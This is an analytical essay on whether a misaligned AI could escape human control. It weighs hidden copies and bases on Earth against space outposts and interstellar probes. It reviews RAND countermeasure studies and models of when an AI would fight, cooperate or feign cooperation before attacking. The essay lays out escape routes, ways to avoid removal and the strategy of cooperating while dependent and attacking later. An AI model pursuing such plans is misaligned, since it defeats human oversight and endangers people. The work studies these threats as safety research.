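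A hidden base could have its own solar panels and need no landlord, but its chips, motors and tools would still come from the human economy. In the Asterisk interview, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Her opponent, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots might do 99% of the work but someone has to be on site for the last 1%. A small base might need few people on site, but it would buy its parts from suppliers who depend on those millions of workers.

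Cotra worries that if AI systems came to need only hundreds or thousands of people, a few willing or coerced helpers could make a takeover much easier. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the physical work. He hopes people would refuse. An AI could rely on people in this way only on Earth, because there are none on an asteroid.

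They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Trial and error would be easier on Earth than in space, since a replacement for a broken part may be only a day away.

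### RAND's three options

A hidden AI that had spread widely would be hard to remove. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, examines three things the United States might do quickly and without other countries' help against an AI that has copied itself around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

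The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. At full strength, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per meter. That puts 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, which could ruin a small device. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce this to about 50 volts, and large data centers may be well shielded too. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so the United States would need about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometers.

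Nobody can find out how well this would work without trying it. It might destroy power grids even if the AI's computers survived, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers disrupting the routing system that network operators share, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical connections. The United States has the most influence over the directory because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are based there. But stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

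The internet's physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and, counting planned ones, more than 600 undersea cables, plus private lines and satellites. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect all of this quickly enough to be useful. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate the hunt for its copies without the internet.

The last option is to use specialized AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin," programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find its copies and delete them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but they are still speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might escape human control, and tight restrictions might make it too weak. The hunter would have an important advantage in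 computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to rely on whatever it could get on scattered machines.

A pulse or an internet shutdown would also do enormous harm to people, who depend on the same power lines and networks as the AI. Vermeer argues that a pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's plans more than it hurt humanity's ability to respond. This dependence gives a widespread AI some protection, because removing it might do more harm than people would accept. An AI in a busy commercial satellite network would also have some of this protection, but an outpost on an asteroid would not, since nobody else would use its power supply.

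These findings apply to an extreme case. Vermeer leaves out local measures, and says that if authorities knew where the AI was, cutting the power there would probably work better. He also assumes that the AI can function without human maintainers, which no AI can do today. A grid collapse would also harm an AI that still needed technicians and new chips.

### Working out who attacked

Humans would also have to recognize that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a cyberattack. In the scenario, the attack took over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't learn that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world until the second half of the two-hour game, which was set a week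 later.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and might move forces to prevent Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks within days. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could do serious harm.

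The players found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure. But many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread so far.

The exercise is better evidence of how officials might argue than of what would work. RAND ran it four times with 50 people in all, about two thirds of whom were analysts rather than current or former officials. Still, the difficulty of attributing an attack seems realistic, and it would help an AI on Earth more than one in space. If copies of an AI were hidden among billions of devices, people might not know who was behind an attack. Telescopes can measure the position of an outpost in space, though people might still not know whether its owners or its AI were in charge.

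### Earth and space side by side

The table compares the two ways of hiding on Earth with an outpost on the Moon or an asteroid.

| | Copies on other people's computers | Hidden base on Earth | Outpost in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of parts | data-center staff replace them | available from ordinary suppliers | only what it brought or can make |
| Energy | the public grid | the grid, fuel or solar panels | plentiful sunlight, but long nights on most of the Moon |
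| Concealment | good while the copies do little | poor once the base becomes an industry | launches are public, though their purpose may not be |
| Exposure to attack | hard to remove without harming other users | hours to days away from police or soldiers | days away on the Moon, often more than a year on an asteroid |
| Time to independence | none while it relies on other people's machines | about 10 years (Cotra) to 50 years (Lee) | probably later than on Earth |
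| If the plan fails halfway | other copies may survive | the AI loses the base, but may have copies elsewhere | the outpost runs down as its chips fail |

Both forecasts in the table are for AI systems that take over existing industry, not for a small base built in secret. Lee's median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that independence never happens. His main reasons are that robots have clumsy hands and break down often, and that practical machines usually take longer to spread than people expect.

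Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will outperform the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, a summary of an interview with her. Such systems could first use human labor to build robots. Within another year or two, they might run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without people. An AI in space would have no human workers to help build its first robots.

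The only direct comparison of Earth and space comes from the chatbot ratings that Yamakawa collected. In four of five runs, the chatbots rated the technologies an AI would need as harder to achieve in space than on Earth. In the fifth run, the chatbot rated them as easier in space, and its ratings implied that an AI there could become self-sufficient within a few decades. Yamakawa suggests that steady sunlight, a stable environment, fewer causes of breakdown and freedom from regulation might explain this. But the same run rated the technologies as hardest when humans gave the most help, which makes little sense, so the chatbot may have read the scale backwards.

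### The case for Earth first

The table points to a general argument against space as an AI's first refuge:

1. To be independent in space, an AI needs robots and factories that can make every part they use, including chips.
2. Machines that could do this on the Moon could, with some changes, do it on Earth.
3. The work is easier on Earth, which has air, water, rich ores, existing factories and spare parts for sale, and the AI would not have to launch anything.
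4. An AI that could build an independent industry in space could therefore build one sooner on Earth.

The third step is well supported. A good nickel ore on Earth, for example, contains 1 to 2% nickel, so an AI would need 50 to 100 kg of ore for each kilogram of metal, compared with 4 tonnes of lunar soil. Space offers some advantages, such as a natural vacuum and steadier sunlight, but they would hardly make up for a shortage of carbon and water.

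A similar argument came up in an online debate about who might control humanity's long-term future. One participant proposed that the competition could have three stages, first for Earth, then for the solar system and finally for the galaxy. Whoever first built a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, would win the second stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that anyone able to build self-reproducing industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too. He argued that everyone with the technology would race to expand at once, because even a one-year delay could be decisive.

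Another participant doubted that the second stage added much. He argued that industry has so much room to grow on Earth that one side could probably gain a decisive advantage without leaving. For example, the 1980 NASA factory would use 1.7 megawatts, while humanity uses about 20 million. The factory's descendants would need more than 23 doublings to use that much, or about 47 years at two years per doubling. While an industry was still small, the extra sunlight in space would matter little to it.

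The proposer of the three stages replied that a country or company that was behind on Earth could invest everything in space and overtake the leader. In his model, a four-year head start would make the first mover's collectors about 80 times as large in area, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. But the first mover would need to start with machinery that could mine asteroids and copy itself. Another commenter pointed out that building it from today's scattered research would take a project larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

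Even the proposer thought the long-term future was about 70% likely to be decided on Earth and 30% in the solar system. He said that a superintelligence on Earth would frighten him even if he controlled a Dyson swarm. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she expects AI systems to colonize space late in their growth, as they near the physical limits to that growth.

### Humans contest Earth

The argument for Earth first is that an AI could make all its own parts there soonest. But a refuge must also be safe from force, and some army could reach an independent factory on Earth within a day. The factory would also be much harder to hide than a computer program, because it would need land, ore and a lot of power, and would give off heat.

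Space makes sense as a first refuge mainly for an AI that could supply itself but not defend itself on Earth, and that would rather leave than fight. An AI strong enough to hold territory against every army would not need to leave, and one too weak to build an independent industry could not survive in space for long.

Distance could help such an AI if its industry grew quickly. If the industry doubled every three months, it would grow by about a quarter in the month that people might need to find and attack it on Earth, but 64-fold in the 18 months that a strike on an asteroid might take.

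Humans also control the launch sites, and the AI's first shipment would have to pass through one. An AI already in open conflict with governments would find it very hard to launch anything, so it would have to leave while people still thought it was harmless, when it might not yet have the technology to survive in space. This weakens the reply, though it works better for a faction, which could send its equipment openly as a business.

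### Companies may do the moving

An AI might already be in orbit when it goes rogue. If SpaceX builds Starmind, AI systems will run there for paying customers, and one that went rogue would not have to arrange a launch. It would start with a large foothold that humans had paid for.

Putting an AI's computers on satellites would not change where it could first become independent. The satellites would carry no mines or factories, and most would fly within range of existing missiles. An AI that took them over would have to acquire mines and factories before the satellites wore out, and the easiest place to do that would still be Earth.

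A commercial factory on the Moon or an asteroid would be a more serious exception. Its owners would already have paid for the seed, solved the early problems and let it grow for years, so an AI that ran it could skip much of the work that makes space the slower option. But the owners would probably import chips as long as that was cheaper than making them. An AI that rebelled would then still have to make its own chips, which is the hardest part of becoming independent, though it would have a large industry to help.

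### Doing both

An AI can copy itself, so it could hide on Earth and build an outpost in space at the same time. Its copies on Earth could earn money, design equipment and order parts for the outpost. The outpost could preserve a copy if people deleted all the others. If humans shut down the internet, the AI's own satellites might keep its copies on Earth connected. Vermeer notes that satellite links would still work if someone disconnected every undersea cable.

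Whether this improves the AI's chances depends on how far one part of the plan endangers the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies hidden on Earth have a 30% chance of surviving and an outpost has a 10% chance. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

But preparing the outpost means buying equipment and dealing with a launch company, which could lead investigators to the copies on Earth. If that lowered the copies' chance of survival from 30% to 20%, the combined figure would be

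1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

The AI would then do slightly better to stay hidden and launch nothing. If the outpost's chance were 25%, the combined chance would be 40% even after the loss on Earth, and the launch would be worth the risk. This reply is therefore the strongest of the three, but it makes space a backup for an AI that is already established on Earth. The backup would become more attractive as launches became routine and more companies sent machinery to the Moon, because one more shipment would attract less attention.

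## Whether the option of leaving makes an AI less likely to fight

An AI that expected humans to shut it down could submit, fight or try to get out of their reach. The option of leaving might make peace more likely, because an AI with somewhere to go has less reason to risk a war. But humans who saw it preparing to leave might have more reason to start one.

### Saklakov's model

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would seize control instead of cooperating. In his model, the AI earns a reward r for each time step it runs. At each step, humans shut it down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The AI also values later rewards less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by γ, a number below 1.

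The AI can end the risk of shutdown by confronting humans, for example by disabling its off switch or using force. This costs it an amount C and the reward for that step, and it always succeeds. The two choices are worth:

cooperating = r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting = −C + γr ÷ (1 − γ)

If the second is larger, the AI fights. With a reward of 1 per step, it fights whenever

C < γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

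For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. It would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. An AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk would give up only 3.7 steps' worth, and one with γ = 0.5 would not fight even if the risk were 50% and fighting brought no extra loss. Saklakov models an aligned AI as having an enormous C because, by its own values, harming or disobeying people is a great loss.

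He then lets humans respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and each side knows what the other stands to gain. Peace can be stable only if the AI would lose something by fighting. Otherwise, humans will strike first, and the AI will expect them to. Even when the AI would lose by fighting, peace isn't certain, because humans may wrongly suspect it and strike first.

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to fight, but his formulas don't support a conclusion that strong. By his own figures, the patient AI above would not fight if the cost were 50. He relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that this reason outweighs all others.

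The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the AI always wins. If losing would leave it with nothing, the patient AI should fight only when its chance of winning is above 50.25 ÷ 99, or about 51%, even if fighting has no other downside.

### Leaving as a third choice

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies that this kind of model treats the Earth as the only place worth controlling. An AI could instead cooperate while it needs human factories, energy and chips, and use the time to build industry elsewhere. As that industry made more of its own parts, humans would have fewer ways to stop the AI. Potapov gives Mars as an example, since it has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen as well as rock, and he thinks the project could take from a few decades to a century.

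An AI able to leave could have selfish reasons to wait rather than fight. In Saklakov's terms, its risk of shutdown, p, would fall as it became less dependent. It would lose more by fighting early, because that would cut off parts it could not yet make. It would also gain more by cooperating than by operating outside the law. Patience, which makes Saklakov's AI more willing to fight, could make this one more willing to wait.

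Potapov leaves the argument qualitative, but Saklakov's formulas can show how large the effect might be. The numbers here are only illustrations. Take the patient AI again, with a reward of 1, and suppose it becomes independent after 20 steps, when p drops from 1% to zero. Each of the first 20 steps is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times the one before, and running forever without risk is worth 100, so

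cooperating = (1 − 0.9801²⁰) ÷ 0.0199 + 0.9801²⁰ × 100 = 16.6 + 66.9 = 83.5

The table compares this with the case where the AI can never leave, and with one where humans grow suspicious and shut the AI down more readily during the 20 steps. The last column shows results if a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | AI fights if the cost is below | Chance of winning it needs if fighting is free |
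|---|---|---|---|
| 1% forever | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 1% for 20 steps, then zero | 83.5 | 15.5 | 84% |
| 2% for 20 steps, then zero | 69.8 | 29.2 | 71% |

The option of leaving reduces what the AI would give up to fight by about two thirds. Doubling the risk before it leaves cancels about 40% of that reduction, and at a risk of about 3.9% per step, the AI would be as willing to fight as if it could not leave.

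The length of the wait matters just as much. If independence takes 50 steps instead of 20, the AI fights whenever the cost of fighting is below 30.5, and if it takes 100 steps, the limit is 42.1. If each step is a year, these waits cover Potapov's range of a few decades to a century. If each step is a month, the AI faces a 1% risk every month, a 20-year project takes 240 steps, and the limit is 48.3, almost the same as with no exit. A distant prospect of leaving would do little to make an AI less likely to fight if it expected humans to shut it down within a few years.

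Potapov's point about the value of cooperation is stronger. Suppose a fight would damage the economy the AI relies on and permanently reduce its reward by a fifth. Fighting would then be worth at most 0.8 × 99 = 79.2, less than the 83.5 it could expect from cooperating for 20 steps and leaving. It would not fight even if the attempt subtracted nothing further from its reward and were certain to succeed. Without a way out, it would still fight if the attempt subtracted less than about 29.

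### Cooperating now and attacking later

An AI that meant to leave in peace and one that meant to return with weapons would behave much the same while they still needed Earth. Both would work hard, keep their agreements and ask for more launches. Potapov's argument explains why an AI might cooperate early, but humans could infer little from that cooperation about what the AI would do later.

Potapov argues that independence removes most of an AI's reasons to fight, since it would no longer fear shutdown or compete for resources on Earth. In the model, this is correct if the risk falls to zero, because the AI would then gain nothing by fighting and would lose at least one step's reward.

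But a small risk might remain, since humans could still send a strike against the AI's outpost or build a rival AI. Suppose this risk is 0.1% per step, and that fighting costs the AI 30 while it depends on Earth but only 5 once it has its own industry. Its plans are then worth:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Fight at once | 69.0 |
| Cooperate and never fight | 77.5 |
| Cooperate for 20 steps, then attack | 79.5 |

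The AI does best to cooperate until it is independent and then attack. With these numbers, a later attack is worthwhile if the AI's losses from fighting would be less than about 8. Independence reduces both the danger humans pose to the AI and its losses from fighting them, and whether attacking is worthwhile depends on which falls further. Potapov's paper doesn't settle which would. A fight across space would be slow for both sides, which might keep the AI's losses high, but an AI with growing industry could wait for a good moment.

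The argument is also weaker for a faction. Police could still arrest its members after its machines became independent and were no longer at risk, so the members might still want control of a government.

### Whether humans would let it go

Potapov concedes that humans might be unable to promise continued cooperation, and that an AI might be unable to prove it would not attack later. Both problems are familiar from the study of war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models two states, one declining and one rising. In the model, the declining state attacks before the balance of power shifts, unless it would lose too much by fighting.

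A foothold that depends on chips from Earth is easy to stop, so humans would be in the position where the model predicts an attack. This dependence gives the AI a reason to cooperate, but it also gives humans their best opportunity to act, and both sides would know that the opportunity would not last.

Even a slight suspicion could justify stopping the AI early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans value the AI's help during the transition at 1 and would lose 100 if it later attacked. Stopping it early means giving up the help but avoiding the loss. They should then stop it if they think a later attack is more than 1% likely, and it is hard to imagine a test that could convince them the risk is lower than that. Saklakov points out that what a complex AI stands to gain from a takeover could be too hard to compute.

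*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory. War destroys things both sides want, so some deal is normally better for both than fighting. Deals fail when the sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep their word. Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and an AI that keeps getting stronger will have reason to demand better terms later.

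His remedies include limiting the growth of AI capabilities and giving AI systems territory, so that the two sides have a border to respect. Space might provide that territory. An agreement that the AI could have certain asteroids but nothing closer to Earth than the Moon would be easy to understand and fairly easy to monitor. But the AI's industry would keep growing behind the border, which would defeat the limit on its power.

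An AI might try to reassure humans by giving something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a state about to gain a decisive advantage through AI signals that it will not abuse its power, and its rival then decides whether to attack while it still can. The signal is convincing only if a state that did plan to abuse its power would lose too much by sending it. An AI could promise never to build a chip plant, or accept hardware that stops working without regular permission from Earth. These would be good signals because they would keep the AI within human reach, but that also means it would not really have left.

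Potapov suggests something close to this for the early stages, with humans supplying critical parts only as long as the AI accepts oversight. That could work while the AI needed the parts. He also expects the peaceful early period to give humans more chance to observe the AI and improve its alignment. This would be a real benefit, but he acknowledges that machinery far from Earth needs more freedom to make its own decisions, which makes human control less direct.

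*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the relationship between humans and AI as an assurance game, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to do the same. It finds that current AI development meets none of the conditions for stable cooperation. Even developers cannot see what their systems are trying to achieve, and the systems have no reason to think humans care about their welfare and no way to respond if humans break a deal. The option of leaving would give an AI some protection against broken deals, but it would not help humans see what the AI wanted.

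Humans would be most likely to let an AI leave if stopping it would do a lot of damage. For example, they might prefer to let it go if it had already spread through computers that people depended on. But an AI in that position would have less need of a refuge in space, since becoming independent on Earth first would probably be easier.

### Taking Earth and space both

Some AI researchers think a powerful AI would not leave humans alone even if it had the whole solar system to expand into. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could take the Earth's energy as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI wanted nothing on it.

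Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another. The second might threaten the first even if humans alone did not. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch people forever or make all its own machinery safe against a rival. This is also a problem for Potapov, because an AI that had already left would have a reason to come back.

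Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare how an AI might treat humans to how humans treat chimpanzees. People have plenty of land elsewhere and mostly wish chimpanzees no harm, but they also want the land and timber in the forests where chimpanzees live. An AI with many goals could satisfy most of them with few resources and still want everything else for a goal that has no limit, such as making ever more certain that it has succeeded or building defenses against aliens. Even an AI that wanted only a few distant solar systems would start from Earth, and might ruin it in the process of leaving.

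The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* takes the opposite view. People could try to wipe out jellyfish but mostly swim away, because avoiding an opponent usually takes less effort than destroying it. The comparison supports Potapov's claim that avoidance is a real alternative. It is weaker evidence about a very capable AI because, as the essay notes, greater ability makes both avoiding and destroying an opponent easier. The comparison is also limited because jellyfish cannot build anything that threatens people.

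In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that companies would keep building AIs after one left. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build a new one. The same would presumably happen if an AI escaped to an asteroid. Peace would then depend on every later AI also leaving peacefully. If each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that ten in a row would is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

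### What sparing the Earth would cost

The usual reply is that an AI with access to the rest of the universe would lose almost nothing by leaving humans alone. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they barely care about.

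Christiano also thinks a moderately advanced AI civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans. If so, Soares's argument about rivals would barely apply to a very powerful AI. It would still matter for an AI with a single young outpost, which would have few resources to spare.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates a delay of probably less than a month and a loss of well below a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. The loss is so small because galaxies move out of reach only over billions of years as the universe expands. He guesses that an AI that had taken over would be about 85% likely to care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, and that this would be enough to save most people from its industrial expansion about 70% of the time.

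If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Some of those deaths would come from the takeover itself, because killing many people might help an AI win. An AI's slight concern for humans would not prevent these deaths, but the option of leaving might, since an AI that could get what it wanted elsewhere would have less need to take over.

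Yudkowsky argues that an AI would need a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, even if it lost very little by doing so. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares an AI that gives up that much sunlight to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford the gift, but he would make it only if he wanted to.

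Christiano would agree that an AI has to want to spare humans, but he thinks it quite likely would. It might pick up some concern for humans from its training, or expect to gain by treating them well. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that even an indifferent AI might spare humanity in case aliens, or someone running the world as a simulation, were judging its behavior.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a little concern for humans would be enough. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort such a weak concern. Many people want to preserve nature, for example, but would remove the parasites. An AI might likewise preserve an edited version of humanity, or keep people in conditions they would hate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what goals training gives an AI, with little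 to do with the size of the solar system. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, and the probabilities on both sides are personal guesses.

The low estimate of what an AI would lose by sparing the Earth also assumes that the AI is patient and has no competitors. If several AI systems were racing to expand, one that waited a month could lose a large share to its rivals, and Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An impatient AI would also lose more by waiting. If each step in Saklakov's example were a month, his AI would lose 1% of everything it valued by waiting one month, ten million times Greenblatt's upper figure of a billionth. A more patient AI would lose much less by sparing the Earth, but in Saklakov's model it would also give up more to get rid of people who could shut it down.

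## Probes sent to other stars

An outpost on an asteroid would remain within range of a strike from Earth, even if the flight took a year or more. A probe to another star could leave that range, and if it could copy itself on arrival, it might start an industry that humans could never remove. Nobody has built such a probe, and proposals for the part that would do the copying range in mass from 30 grams to 500 tonnes.

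### A mission step by step

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, made the first quantitative engineering study of the idea. He enlarged Daedalus, a starship that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed in the 1970s, and called the result REPRO. Its mission would run as follows:

1. Launch. The ship starts near Jupiter with about 10 million tonnes of fusion fuel, mined from the planet's atmosphere. Its engines burn for four years and bring it to 12% of the speed of light.
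2. Cruise. It coasts for 43 years toward Barnard's star, six light-years away.
3. Braking. It turns around and fires its engines for about four more years, until it is moving at less than 10 km/s.
4. Finding material. It enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet. The moon supplies rock and metal, and the planet supplies fuel.
5. Building industry. It lands a 443-tonne seed, which builds a factory over about 500 years.
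6. Sending copies. The factory produces one complete new ship every 500 years, largely because the fuel takes so long to collect.

Astronomers have since found four planets around Barnard's star, all smaller than the Earth. They have found no giant planet, so REPRO would have to use Freitas's alternative, a very large comet. An AI choosing a destination today would know more about the nearby stars than Freitas did, but it would still have to plan for surprises.

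### From von Neumann to Tipler

In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed that a civilization could send probes to wait near other stars and contact anyone they found there, but his probes did not reproduce. In the late 1970s several writers combined his idea with von Neumann's work on machines that copy themselves, which was not about spaceflight. Freitas and Merkle point out that people often wrongly credit the combination to the physicist Frank Tipler, who took it up slightly later and made it famous.

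Tipler's main argument was about cost. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him as saying that the builders need to pay for only a few probes, enough for one to succeed in copying itself, and that reaching the rest of the Galaxy then costs them nothing. He estimated that the copies could fill the Galaxy in 300 million years.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that such probes would be far too dangerous to build. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that unchecked copying could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years, and concluded that any species able to build one would know not to. This is a good reason for humans not to build them, but it would restrain a rogue AI only if the AI feared its own copies. It might, because copies it could not control could become rivals.

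### Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extended the idea to other galaxies. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it yet. They assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and to automate any task. Because an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they consider 30 grams reasonable for a replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, including its AI. Their upper limit for the replicator, 500 tonnes, comes from Freitas's design.

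The power to launch the probes would come from a Dyson swarm. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometer of solar panels, mine the planet and launch collectors into orbit around the Sun. The collectors would beam back energy for more mining. Even if each batch took five years to make and place, the machines would use up the planet in 31 years, with most of the digging in the last four. The swarm would then power coilguns, long rows of electromagnets that would launch probes toward every galaxy within reach.

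| Braking engine | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Energy of motion of each probe | Number of probes | Time to launch them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules | 230 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

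These times hold if the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into electricity and the launchers are 50% efficient. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would take 938 to 11,400 years.

One probe to a nearby star might be enough for an AI trying to escape, which would not need to reach every galaxy. But even one of the 35-tonne probes would carry as much energy as humanity now uses in about nine months. Most of the probe's mass is needed to slow its 30-gram replicator on arrival.

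### Why braking is harder than launching

A launcher can stay at home, draw on the power of a whole star and fire again. At the destination there is nothing to catch the probe, so it must carry its own brakes and fuel, and the launcher must accelerate those too. Near the speed of light, the rocket equation becomes

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(artanh(v ÷ c) ÷ (w ÷ c))

where v is the probe's speed, w the exhaust speed and c the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds are about 4% of light speed for fission and 8.4% for fusion. The table shows how many kilograms must leave home for each kilogram that stops at the other end.

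| Speed, as a share of light speed | Fission brakes | Fusion brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 kg | 1.1 kg |
| 10% | 12.5 kg | 3.3 kg |
| 20% | 165 kg | 11 kg |
| 50% | 1 million kg | 675 kg |

Real engines would probably do much worse. At REPRO's speed of 12% of the speed of light, the same formula gives a ratio of about 4 for fusion, but Freitas scaled up the more detailed Daedalus design and found that stopping each tonne of payload took 107 tonnes of ship. REPRO also carries its own launch engines, which multiply its mass by another factor of 100. Armstrong and Sandberg say rocket efficiency is one of the two weakest points in their design.

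A probe might brake without fuel with a magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop whose field would drag against the thin gas between the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such sails out of their analysis to be cautious, and nobody has flown one.

The mass of the replicator matters even more than the type of engine. The next table assumes that probes travel at 10% of light speed and use fission to brake. The 70 kg row is for a hypothetical small asteroid probe that could copy itself completely, which no existing design can do.

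| Replicator | Mass at launch | Energy of motion, as time at humanity's present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 0.4 kg | 9 seconds |
| 70 kg | 880 kg | 5.5 hours |
| 500 tonnes | 6,300 tonnes | 4.5 years |

Even the smallest of these probes would need an enormous launcher. A coilgun that accelerated it at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity would have to be 4.6 million km long, 12 times the distance to the Moon. Lasers or particle beams could push the probe without a barrel, but building them would also take a large industry in space, which a weak AI would not have. An AI that owned such an industry would probably already have a refuge in the solar system, so a probe would only be a backup.

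A slow probe would need less energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers a 10 kg probe moving at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy would be 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer near Earth's orbit in nine hours. But the probe would take 424 years to reach Proxima Centauri, almost nine times as long as Voyager 1 has lasted so far, and humans would have centuries to overtake it.

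### A probe that can import nothing

The most practical design for a self-copying probe, described in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020), is a much more modest spacecraft of under 100 kg that would work among the asteroids of the solar system. A robotic arm would scoop up material, and the probe would mix metal powder with a binder, print parts from the mixture and heat them until the metal fused. The arm would then assemble the parts.

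The probe could make 47 of its 70 kg, which Borgue and Hein round to 70%. It could not make its chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers and lenses, or the wiring in its motors. Each copy would therefore need 23 kg of parts from Earth, so a probe that set out with 230 kg of them could have at most ten descendants. This might still be worthwhile for exploring asteroids, because after about 17 copies, launching the probe would cost less than launching ordinary ones. At 90% self-replication, it would take only four copies.

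Borgue and Hein thought AI was too immature in 2020 to run a complete factory, so their probe would rely on Earth for some functions. AI has since advanced far more than asteroid mining has. But they also kept the probe in the solar system because of its power supply. Sunlight near Jupiter is less than a twentieth as strong as near Earth, and asteroids contain well under one part per million of uranium and thorium, too little for a small probe to fuel a reactor with.

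A probe to another star would need complete closure, since no delivery could arrive for decades and a rogue AI might have nobody left at home to send one. It could use spare chips until they ran out. Ellery notes that a distant probe could receive new designs by radio, so only physical parts are impossible to import in time.

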